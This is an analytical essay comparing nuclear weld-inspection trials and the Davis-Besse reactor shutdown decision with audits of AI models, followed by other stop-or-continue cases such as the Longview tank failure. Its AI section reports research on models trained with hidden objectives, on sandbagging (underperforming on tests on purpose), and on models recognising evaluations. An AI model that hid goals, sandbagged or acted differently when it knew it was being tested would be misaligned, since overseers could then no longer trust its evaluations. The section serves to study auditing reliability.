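Blind trials on reactor steel go back to the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), a series that began with thick welded plates containing deliberate flaws. According to Meyer and Heasler, its third phase, from 1986 into the early 1990s, showed that inspections at the time had limited reliability. False-alarm rates were high, and performance varied widely with the technique, the procedure and the surface from which the inspectors worked.

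PARENT came two decades later and used commercial inspection companies. Fourteen teams applied 23 procedures in 71 inspections. Most of the work was on welds that join two different metals, where a reactor's hot water can cause stress corrosion cracking. In the main test, the teams found 65% of the cracks in those welds. They also raised a false alarm on about 3% of 25 mm stretches of sound weld, or 1.2 false alarms per metre. The weld around a pipe 30 cm across is nearly a metre long, so inspecting a sound one would produce about one false alarm on average.

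Detection depended heavily on the size of the pipe and on the side that the teams could reach.

| Weld and side examined | 5 mm deep | 10 mm deep | 15 mm deep | 30 mm deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipe, from outside | 28% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Large pipe, from inside | 22% | 59% | 88% | 100% |
| Large pipe, from outside | 10% | 20% | 34% | 79% |

Stress corrosion cracks of this type start on the inside, where the water is. Inspecting from the inside is more reliable, but it generally requires opening up the system and so tends to be more disruptive. If an owner inspects from the outside to shorten an outage, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the pipe is sound, because outside inspection misses four out of five cracks of 10 mm in large pipes.

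The differences between teams were larger still. On the small-pipe blocks, the estimated chance of detecting a 10 mm crack ranged from 23% to 97% depending on the procedure. If the chance of such a crack was 10% before the inspection, then by Bayes' rule a clean report would lower it to 0.3% with the best procedure but only to 7.9% with the worst, even though the two reports would look the same.

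Equipment explains only part of this. One team had the two lowest scores among the qualified procedures, 23% with conventional ultrasound and 33% with phased-array ultrasound, which steers the beam electronically. Another team scored 81% and 84% with the same two technologies. A third team scored 89% with a phased-array procedure that closely resembled the one that scored 33%, except that a machine moved the probe. Meyer and Heasler mention equipment and human factors as possible causes but do not settle on one.

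The team that scored 81% and 84% performed much like the weaker team when inspecting large pipes from the outside. Its estimated detection rate for a 10 mm crack was 16% with either technology, compared with the weaker team's 15% and 24%. A detection rate therefore seems specific to a particular combination of team, method and part, and it is risky to apply it to another.

Formal qualification did not guarantee a high chance of detection either. All but one of the procedures had qualified under their own country's rules. The unqualified one had an estimated 26% chance of detecting a 10 mm crack in the small pipes, which was better than one qualified procedure and worse than the rest.

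Detection rates also change over time. Between 2005 and 2008, the NRC and its partners ran a similar trial, PINC, on test blocks with simulated cracks. For a 10 mm crack in a small pipe, phased-array detection rose from 51% in PINC to 87% in PARENT, while conventional ultrasound fell from 51% to 43%. The cracks and teams were different, so these figures are not a clean measure of progress. Even so, they give planners reason to be wary of detection rates from old trials, which may be too low or too high.

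An operator who wants to keep running with a known crack also needs to know how deep it is, which inspectors find hard to measure. In an early NRC-funded US trial, the depths estimated by seven field teams showed little correlation with the true depths. PARENT teams did better, with a typical error of 5.5 mm on small pipes. The error ranged from 1.8 mm for the best procedure to 13.9 mm for the worst, and only two of the nine procedures came within the 3.2 mm that the American engineering code requires.

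### Audits of AI models with planted faults

In the AI version of these trials, researchers train a model to have a particular fault. Inspectors, who may be people or other AI models, then have to work out what the fault is.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes an early trial in which four teams searched for a concealed aim in a single model, and three found it. Rao and colleagues cited this exercise as evidence that access to the training data matters, and it is useful for that purpose. It is a poor measure of the detection rate, because three successes out of four are compatible with any true rate between about 19% and 99%. All four teams also faced the same fault, so we can't tell from their results how often such teams would find a different one.

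Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more faults in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of an open-weight model. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses about its fault. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the auditor used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts.

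As with the welds, results varied widely around the overall rate. In ordinary conversation, the auditor identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When the auditor could also read the results of a separate automated testing program, the figures were 37 of 64 and 41 of 64. The second arrangement was slightly worse overall, at 30.9%, but much better at identifying deference, which is a practical reason to combine audit methods.

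The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers planted the fault. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool helped far less with models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations. This makes the results hard to apply, because it isn't clear which training method, if either, resembles the way faults arise in ordinary training.

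Some tools exposed useful clues when the researchers tested them alone but did not raise the auditor's success rate, partly because the auditor underused them or couldn't tell the clues from noise. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools, but it would also have to audit stronger models, so 58% could be too low or too high for an audit today.

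*AuditBench* does not measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted fault. Nine wrong guesses were not penalized if the tenth was right. An auditor of a real model does not know whether it has a fault, and reporting a fault that isn't there could lead a developer to withdraw a sound product.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The fault they planted was sandbagging, which means performing below real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were sound, but some had odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

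They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two faulty models, missing the other and wrongly judging all three sound ones faulty. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the fault they had missed, but still got only two of the five models right. Without inspecting any of the models, they could have got the same score by calling all five faulty, or got three right by calling all five sound.

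Taylor and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to estimate detection rates. One hit in two attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99%. The false alarms are somewhat more informative, because three out of three would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate for such models were below about 37%. But the first team had designed the sound models to look suspicious, so the rate for ordinary models may well be lower.

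The fault was easier to repair than to diagnose. Training a faulty model on a single correct answer from the affected test restored its full performance every time. The same training also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to remove the fault could train every model this way, much as an airline retires a part at a fixed age without looking for cracks. The developer would still have to guess which test a model was sandbagging on, because training on examples from other tests did not restore performance.

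### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is common in recent AI models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

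A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how the company used tools that read a model's internal state, and a second model that judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The second model judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

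That omission matters for anyone trying to interpret a clean audit. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, p₀ the probability of detecting a fault when it does not recognise the test, and p₁ the probability when it does. The overall probability of detection is

p = (1 − a) × p₀ + a × p₁.

Suppose that p₀ is 90% and that the model recognises 96% of tests, which is the most pessimistic reading of the AISI figure. If recognition makes no difference, p₁ and p are also 90%. If the audit always misses the fault when the model recognises the test, p₁ is zero and p is 3.6%. If the chance of a fault was 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 1.1% in the first case and to 9.7% in the second. So a high rate of recognition does not by itself make a clean result useless, but the result can't be much use to someone who has no idea what p₁ is.

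Even the value of a is uncertain. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company has been making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal use. This should reduce a, but researchers can't be sure by how much if they can't detect every case of recognition.

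Weld trials have a milder form of this problem, in which it is the inspectors who know they are in a test. They can expect the blocks to contain cracks, so they may search harder than they would at a plant where nearly every weld is sound. If so, they will detect a smaller share of cracks at the plant than in the trial.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Trial organisers rarely have enough natural faults, so they manufacture them. Most of the cracks in PARENT's pipe welds formed as molten weld metal solidified, and a few came from a laboratory process that imitates stress corrosion. Meyer and Heasler say that none of the cracks came from real service, and they recommend research into how closely their signals match those from service cracks. The surfaces of the pipe-weld blocks were also close to ideal, and conditions were easier than at a plant. The rates in the table are therefore more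 likely to be too high than too low. Comparisons between procedures should be more reliable, because all of the teams worked under the same favourable conditions.

Even artificial cracks of one type can vary greatly in how easy they are to find. In a separate early round, six teams each found all three laboratory-grown stress corrosion cracks. In the main test, only three of seven inspections found a fourth crack made by the same general process. With so few cracks, an organiser could happen to choose easy ones and report a 100% detection rate in good faith.

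One response is to create test cases by computer. *Results of a Virtual Round Robin Study to Estimate Probability of Detection* describes a trial that used virtual flaws, which researchers make by adding flaw signals to recorded scans. This avoids much of the expense of making blocks and shipping them between countries. But it tests how well people interpret the data, not how well they move a probe around an awkward pipe.

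Nobody can say with confidence whether planted faults in AI models are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues give reasons for both. A fault that researchers train in directly need not appear in the model's written reasoning, but an accidental one might, which would make it easier to notice. But the planted faults in their trial may have been unusually easy to remove by further training, and a fault that grew out of a model's wider goals might be harder to remove this way.

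Hidden tendencies also lack an agreed measure of size, like the depth of a crack, from which engineers could estimate a warning time. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each planted behaviour appeared in scenarios designed to bring it out. That frequency might eventually serve as the horizontal axis of a detection curve, but it would be an imperfect substitute for depth because a rare behaviour can be more dangerous than a common one.

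Finally, organisers can plant only faults that somebody has imagined, though they can make sure the inspection tools' builders have not practised on all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on six of the 14 behaviours and then tested on all 14, so eight were new to the tools. But the researchers had thought of all 14 themselves. Nobody has a detection curve for kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, so a planner who reserves some probability for such faults can't use a trial like these to reduce it.

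## Davis-Besse: a reactor allowed to run before its inspection

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted its owner, FirstEnergy, to stop the reactor by the end of the year and look for cracks, but then let it run seven weeks longer. The NRC's risk estimate for those weeks covered only one way a crack could cause an accident. When the reactor stopped, workers found a different kind of damage, corrosion that had eaten through six inches of steel. Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency.

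### Seven extra weeks

The reactor vessel's lid, or head, was a carbon steel cap 18 feet across with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The hot, high-pressure water below contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel.

The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that can crack in reactor water, and operators had reported leaks from such nozzles since 1986. The cracks the NRC knew about were axial, meaning they ran along the length of the nozzle, and it considered them slow-growing and no immediate danger. A circumferential crack, which runs around the nozzle, is worse because the nozzle can snap and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole through which cooling water escapes. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found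 large circumferential cracks in several nozzles.

That August, the NRC asked the operators of the reactors most like Oconee's to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A thorough inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) says the request was meant to limit workers' exposure to radiation. Three engineering professors who advised GAO reported that FirstEnergy had pressed hard for a delay on financial grounds.

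NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November the agency told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor slightly cooler until then (598°F instead of 605°F), and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came out. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because such a small temperature change would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff did expect the operator to reduce the risk significantly, but the NRC learned only after agreeing to the delay that this person would also have other duties.

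The NRC made its decision at a meeting on 28 November. According to GAO's advisers, NRC manager Brian Sheron asked the staff whether they could accept the February date, and three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The second question shifted the burden of proof from showing that the plant was safe to showing that it was unsafe. An engineer who doubted that the nozzles were sound, but could not show that one was about to fail, would have answered no to both questions.

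The reactor ran until 16 February without an accident. The inspection then found three nozzles leaking through axial cracks, one of which had also begun to crack around its circumference. On 6 March, another of the three tipped over while workers were repairing it and came to rest against its neighbour, which could not have happened if the surrounding steel had been sound. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and saw a cavity the size of a pineapple. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the lining, which had bulged and begun to crack, still held back the water. The planned inspection had found the cracked nozzles, but workers found the cavity because a repair went wrong.

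### A probable leak and the demand for proof

The NRC had good reason in 2001 to think that Davis-Besse was leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely.

FirstEnergy counted 16 leaking nozzles in 15 reactor-years at five of the sister reactors, or about 1.1 a year for each reactor. If leaks start at random at that rate, the chance that at least one started at Davis-Besse between its refuelling in April 2000 and the end of 2001 is 1 − e^(−1.1 × 1.7), or about 85%. That excludes any leak that an earlier inspection had missed. FirstEnergy gave the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety another estimate, of 8.8 leaking nozzles.

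The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles and required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found a leak. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* confirms that the agency would have required a shutdown if it had known of the leak. But NRC officials believed they could not order one based on other plants' cracks and a manager's opinion. They wanted direct proof, which nobody could get without stopping the reactor, a situation GAO called a Catch-22.

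Requiring proof before ordering a shutdown works well enough for violations an inspector can see while a plant is running. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. When a failure is hidden, the same standard almost never allows the NRC to order a shutdown.

NRC staff got around the problem by basing the draft order on the possibility of a hazardous condition, arguing that the required inspections were too weak to reveal cracked nozzles. They had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so they used the five safety principles in the guidance for judging changes to a plant's licence.

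| Principle | Staff's view in mid-September 2001 |
|---|---|
| The plant meets current requirements | Met |
| It keeps enough defence in depth, meaning several barriers between the fuel and the public | Not met, because the required inspections were inadequate |
| It keeps enough safety margin | Not met, for the same reason |
| The risk of core damage rises only slightly | Not met, because the estimate was close to unacceptable and very uncertain |
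| The operator monitors the parts in question | Not met, because the required inspections were inadequate |

Later that autumn, the staff concluded that the plant probably failed the first principle too. The guidance did not cover how to weigh the principles against each other or what to do if a plant failed them. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's offers changed the staff's view of any of the five principles. The NRC sent the company a written assessment a year after the decision, but its four-page evaluation did not fully explain how the plant met the principles.

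The deadline was also hard to defend. Sheron told GAO's advisers that the 31 December date could as easily have been the end of February or March. So when FirstEnergy challenged the deadline, the NRC had no calculation to show why February was too late. The advisers suggested that the agency should have used a risk estimate to set the date, which seems right, though the estimate it eventually produced would have been a poor guide.

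### Signs of a leak

The NRC let a plant lose up to 1 gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit. Operators calculated the leak rate by comparing the water they expected to have with the water they could account for, and the result could change between positive and negative from day to day. Checking leakage against the limit therefore had almost no chance of detecting a cracked nozzle.

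The total leak rate was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998, then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, and NRC inspectors concluded that the repair had been effective. A leak from the nozzle by the cavity would explain only part of the remaining increase, so no one could have identified that nozzle from the leak rate alone.

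Other signs were stronger. According to GAO, the air coolers inside the reactor building seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers had to clean boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors usually lasted a month, but from 1998 to 2002 boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters also began to collect rust particles, a sign that carbon steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors described the trouble as a distraction to the plant's staff.

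A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had then cleaned the head, although they had not finished cleaning it.

Each sign had an innocent explanation because flanges and valves above the head also leaked. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job and so came to treat a symptom as normal, much as NASA had with eroded sealing rings on the shuttle. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so gave Davis-Besse less attention, which made the plant's record more likely to stay clean. From spring 2000, NRC inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage, which was below the limit, disappeared from their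 reports.

The people inspecting the head also had a poor view of it, because they worked through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, that plant staff called mouse-holes. According to the NRC, FirstEnergy's managers cancelled a plan for better access in 1992. It was proposed again in 1994, and the company approved the money in 1998, scheduled the work for 2002, then postponed it until 2004. Every other owner of a reactor of this design had made the change. Putting it off probably mattered more than the seven weeks, because it weakened every visual inspection for a decade.

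### The NRC's estimate

The risk calculation needed two numbers. The first was the chance per year that a nozzle would crack, come out and leave a hole, and the NRC settled on 0.02, or 1 in 50. The second was the chance that emergency cooling would then fail and the core would be damaged. For this the NRC used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The product is the increase in core damage frequency:

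0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the delay added a core damage probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year × 0.13, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC reported 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. Both the yearly rate and the probability over the delay exceeded the agency's own guidelines.

| Measure | NRC's estimate | NRC's guideline | Estimate divided by guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
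| Increase in core damage frequency | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁵ a year | 5.4 |
| Added probability over seven weeks, as reported | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Added probability over seven weeks, by simple scaling | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 |

The yearly guideline is for permanent changes to a plant. The NRC would generally refuse a change if the increase was above 10⁻⁵, ask for more analysis if it was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and generally agree if it was below 10⁻⁶. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ comes from guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, for example by letting it run longer with equipment out of service. The increase was large by either measure, since the plant's normal core damage frequency was only about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

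NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks and because they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. In 2004 they added that the yearly limit applied to an average over the year. On that reading, the increase is 7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which falls in the middle band. The reading is partly reasonable, because seven weeks at a raised risk is less dangerous than a permanent change that adds the same risk every year. But GAO's advisers found it inconsistent with the guidance, and it gives no reason not to apply the limit for temporary conditions.

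The 0.02 estimate was also sensitive to assumptions. FirstEnergy had estimated 0.0026, partly because it assumed its earlier visual inspections would have missed a leak only 5% of the time. NRC staff gave those inspections no credit and got 0.034, thirteen times as much. The operator and regulator therefore disagreed almost entirely about how much weight to give a clean inspection through the mouse-holes. FirstEnergy cited an analysis of human error for its 5%, but that analysis put the chance of a miss at 6% to 11%, and the company did not explain why it used a lower figure. Using the analysis's figures would have raised FirstEnergy's estimate only slightly.

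An NRC analyst then lowered 0.034 to 0.02, reasoning that the crack-growth figures behind it were pessimistic. Without that adjustment, the probability for seven weeks would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit of 10⁻⁵ in one of the nuclear industry's guidelines. Together, the adjustment and the later rounding cut the probability by more than half, and the NRC did not record its reasons for either at the time.

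It is unclear how much the estimate affected the decision. One official told GAO that the data were too weak for a good probabilistic decision and that he had favoured the shutdown order. Another said he had ignored the estimate, while others accepted the February date largely because of it.

### Corrosion, axial cracks and uncertainty

The estimate covered only circumferential cracks that could make a nozzle come out. It left out axial cracks, which rarely break a nozzle but let water through, and the damage that leaking water could do to the head. Both omissions came from NRC staff's mistaken belief that water escaping at about 600°F would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless boric acid. GAO's advisers explained that evaporation also concentrates the acid in any remaining liquid, making it far more corrosive, and that the acid can collect in the long, narrow space of a crack through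 a thick head.

The risk of boric acid corrosion was already known. After two plants found serious corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987, an industry study concluded that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to 4 inches of steel a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, published further tests in 1998. An NRC official said that the agency had not considered those data because the institute had never formally submitted the report. The institute replied that the report was widely available and that the NRC charged a fee for submissions.

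The NRC had considered this kind of damage before. By its own account, it agreed with the industry in 1993 that operators would notice a leaking nozzle before the head corroded badly. An internal memo of December 1994 estimated that it would take 6 to 9 years or more before corrosion could threaten the head, and concluded that cracking was not a short-term safety issue. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle by the cavity had been leaking for 6 to 8 years. The memo's estimate was about right, but nobody used it to set a date for looking under the deposits.

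The staff also gave no uncertainty range for the 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ estimate. They told GAO's advisers that it was accurate to within a factor of two or three, without giving a basis. The advisers thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of questionable value. Several NRC staff believed that the agency's guidance already accounted for unknown events, such as the damage to the head, by requiring defence in depth. The advisers doubted that applying the guidance alone could account for them.

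### The risk the plant actually ran

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that, over the year before the discovery, the plant's faults had raised the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. That is about 110 times the yearly figure from 2001.

The 2001 estimate was not far off for the accident it described, a nozzle coming out. In the later analysis, the chance of that was about 1% a year, half the earlier figure. But the chance of losing cooling water by any route was about 20%, nearly all of it from the cavity. The most important path to core damage began with a large break in the head, which had a 3% chance of happening during the year.

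The other half of the calculation was also wrong. After a large leak, a reactor's pumps have to draw the spilled water from a sump in the floor and recirculate it. In September 2002, with the fuel removed, FirstEnergy found that loose coatings and debris could have blocked the sump. In October it found that debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Parts of these hidden problems dated from the plant's construction.

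With the sump and pumps at their normal reliability, the damaged head alone raised the risk by more than 10⁻⁴. The combined faults raised it by 6 × 10⁻³. The NRC had argued that the safety systems could handle a break 20 times the area of the hole a failed lining would have left, and that sump blockage was unlikely to be a serious threat. Later inspections found faults in the equipment on which that argument depended.

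The later figure is uncertain too. It relies on experts' judgement of how fast the cavity grew, and it ranged from several in a thousand to several in a hundred under different assumptions about the sump. It also covers a whole year, not just the seven weeks. If the risk had been even throughout the year, the seven weeks would account for about 8 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 160 times the figure that the NRC reported. The last weeks were probably more dangerous than average because the head was getting worse.

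Nobody knows how close the lining came to bursting. A firm working for FirstEnergy calculated that it could withstand more than 5,000 pounds per square inch. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a spare vessel head with an imitation cavity, it burst at 2,000 pounds in one test and 2,700 in another. The reactor ran at 2,185. GAO reports that in May 2004 the NRC's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date was six weeks after the actual shutdown, near the lower end of that range.

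### The NRC's defence

The NRC maintained that the cracks matched its staff's assumptions and so confirmed that the decision was adequate. NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, took the same cracks as vindicating the staff who had wanted to enforce the December date. The cracks support the staff's crack model but can't support the decision as a whole, because it also relied on there being no other serious damage.

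GAO acknowledged that hindsight makes the NRC look worse than it should. Given the limited information at the time, GAO did not necessarily question the decision to let the reactor keep running. It objected to how the NRC had reached that decision, because the agency had relied on guidance meant for other decisions, set an unrealistic standard of evidence, used a faulty risk estimate and kept few records.

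Some of that information was also false. The NRC complained that GAO had overlooked how heavily a regulator must rely on operators to tell the truth. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. According to the NRC, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about whether the plant was safe to run beyond 31 December. A jury convicted two men in 2007 of concealing facts and making false statements, and acquitted a third. The deception is a valid but partial defence of the NRC, because the agency's own inspectors knew about the clogged filters and the rust, and no one had misled it about the sister reactors.

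The NRC's motives were also disputed. ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reported that the agency's inspector general had found that staff allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The commissioners unanimously rejected this finding. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to settle the question, because the agency had not written down its reasons for the deferral.

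If the delay was meant to save money, it was a poor financial decision. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004, and the shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company would have borne much of that expense even with a December shutdown, because the cavity was already there. An inspection several years earlier might have avoided that expense.

### France and Japan

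Other countries had taken the cracks more seriously. GAO reports that France required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. Operators who found signs of cracking had to inspect even more often, which became so expensive that they replaced the heads instead. Japan replaced the heads it considered most likely to crack, although nobody had found cracks in them.

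In France, inspection was already a condition of running a reactor, so the regulator did not have to prove that a particular one was leaking. Japan's policy resembled the airlines' practice of retiring a critical part at a fixed age. Under both policies, plants probably replaced some heads that had years of life left, but nobody had to decide, a few weeks before a deadline, how much evidence would justify a special shutdown.

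The United States moved towards the French approach after 2002. The NRC ordered the owners of susceptible plants to examine the surface of the head and look for cracks before any leak began. In 2010 one of these inspections found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse again. In the NRC's view, the damage could have progressed as it did in 2002 without that inspection.

### Guidance on when to shut a plant down

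GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on shutdown decisions, with a weight for each factor and a standard for judging the evidence. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules were enough in the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers should decide the rare unclear ones after consulting the experts. This was a weak argument for leaving the process alone, because senior managers had decided the Davis-Besse case that way in November 2001, when the NRC let the reactor keep running.

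The agency wrote guidance anyway. A version of it, NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2005), became public sixteen months after GAO's report. The fifth revision, NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), describes the guidance and a separate procedure for issuing safety orders as the response to GAO's recommendations.

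Under the 2020 version, staff must first ask whether a newly discovered problem calls for immediate action, such as a shutdown order. Reasons for immediate action include serious damage to several safety barriers, or a core damage frequency of around 10⁻³ a year or more with the fault present. Staff must record the basis for their answer within one month. The guidance also warns them about biases such as favouring the existing situation and looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

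The NRC did not set the weights GAO wanted, because its staff considered the inputs to such decisions too different to combine by a formal method. They concentrated on recording the inputs clearly. The agency still bears the burden of proof when a plant appears to comply with its licence, although staff may now argue from a rough upper estimate of the risk or from qualitative evidence.

The numerical test would not have stopped Davis-Besse in 2001. Adding the NRC's estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the plant's normal core damage frequency gives about 10⁻⁴ a year, a tenth of the level that now prompts the question. The 2005 figure of 6 × 10⁻³ is six times that level, but nobody could have calculated it without knowing about the cavity, the sump and the pumps. The other tests might have worked better, because the staff had already decided in September 2001 that they could not vouch for the plant's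 defence in depth or its safety margins.

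## Tanks, schools, bridges, reactor cores, heart valves and aircraft: other decisions to stop or carry on

Davis-Besse was one decision by one regulator. Six other cases, five from outside the nuclear industry, raise the same questions: what people knew, how well they could inspect the damage, what harm or expense stopping would cause, what they decided and what happened afterwards.

| System | What people knew | How far they could inspect it | Cost of stopping | Decision | What followed |
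|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical tank in Longview, Washington | Walls were thinner than the safe minimum | Well, from outside, during use | Lost storage or production | Carry on | The tank burst and killed 11 |
| English schools with aerated concrete | Panels could fall without warning | Easy to identify, hard to judge its condition | Lost classrooms | Vacate until safe | Most schools kept teaching in person |
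| German bridges like the Carola Bridge | Similar steel had failed in Dresden | Poorly | Long detours | Close some, restrict others | One reopened with a weight limit, another came down |
| British graphite reactor cores | Bricks crack with age | A sample, during shutdowns | Lost electricity | Short runs between inspections | The cracked reactors retired without an accident |
| Björk–Shiley heart valves | Some broke, usually fatally | Barely, at first | A dangerous operation | Replace only the riskier valves | Most patients kept theirs |
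| Boeing 737 MAX | An older model had cracks | Well, during maintenance | Small for a planned check | Inspect, but keep flying | No cracks reported by August 2026 |

### A tank that had failed its inspection

A contractor found the damage to the Longview tank ten months before it failed. The tank belonged to the paper maker Nippon Dynawave and could hold 1.2 million gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks down wood chips. In July 2025 the contractor measured the tank's steel wall from the outside with ultrasound. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), parts of the lower wall were well below the calculated safe thickness. The contractor rated the tank "not fit for continued service" without repairs and recommended an internal inspection.

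The company kept using the tank normally and ordered two more external inspections, in October and February. Both found the same problem, and the company continued to use the tank.

The American Petroleum Institute's standard API 653 covered this situation, and the company's own procedures referred to it. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026), the owner of a tank with walls thinner than the minimum must repair it, reduce how much it holds, or retire it. Managers discussed these options in emails but took none of them.

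Reducing the level was probably the quickest of the three. The liquid's pressure stretches the wall around its circumference, and the stress at any height is roughly

stress = ρ × g × H × R / t,

where ρ is the liquid's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, H is the depth of liquid above that point, R is the tank's radius and t is the wall's thickness. If corrosion removes 30% of the thickness, the stress rises by 43%. Filling the tank to only 70% of its former depth brings the stress at the bottom back to its old value.

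A written limit on the tank's level might not have been enough, though. On 26 May 2026, a fault in the vessel that cooks the wood chips stopped liquor from leaving the tank, while more kept arriving from elsewhere in the mill. By 6:22 a.m. the tank was about 90% full. It burst at about 7:09, while maintenance crews were in workshops around the courtyard where it stood, waiting for their morning meetings. The mill relied on the tank for storage during disruptions like this one, so a lower limit would have worked only if something had also stopped the inflow.

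Money and timing seem to have influenced the delay. Infobae's *Multan por más de USD 10 millones a Nippon Dynawave* (2026) cites a Seattle Times report about an internal email, sent 20 months before the collapse, whose writer said the thinned walls needed repair but tied the decision to budget and production. A maintenance supervisor told a sheriff's deputy that the tank was due for replacement the following year, as Neumann reported in *Records show ruptured tank at Longview paper mill was being worked on* (2026). A planned replacement can make each further month look like a short wait, much as the planned refuelling did at Davis-Besse. Some employees had heard that the tank had failed an inspection, but several knew of no safety problem.

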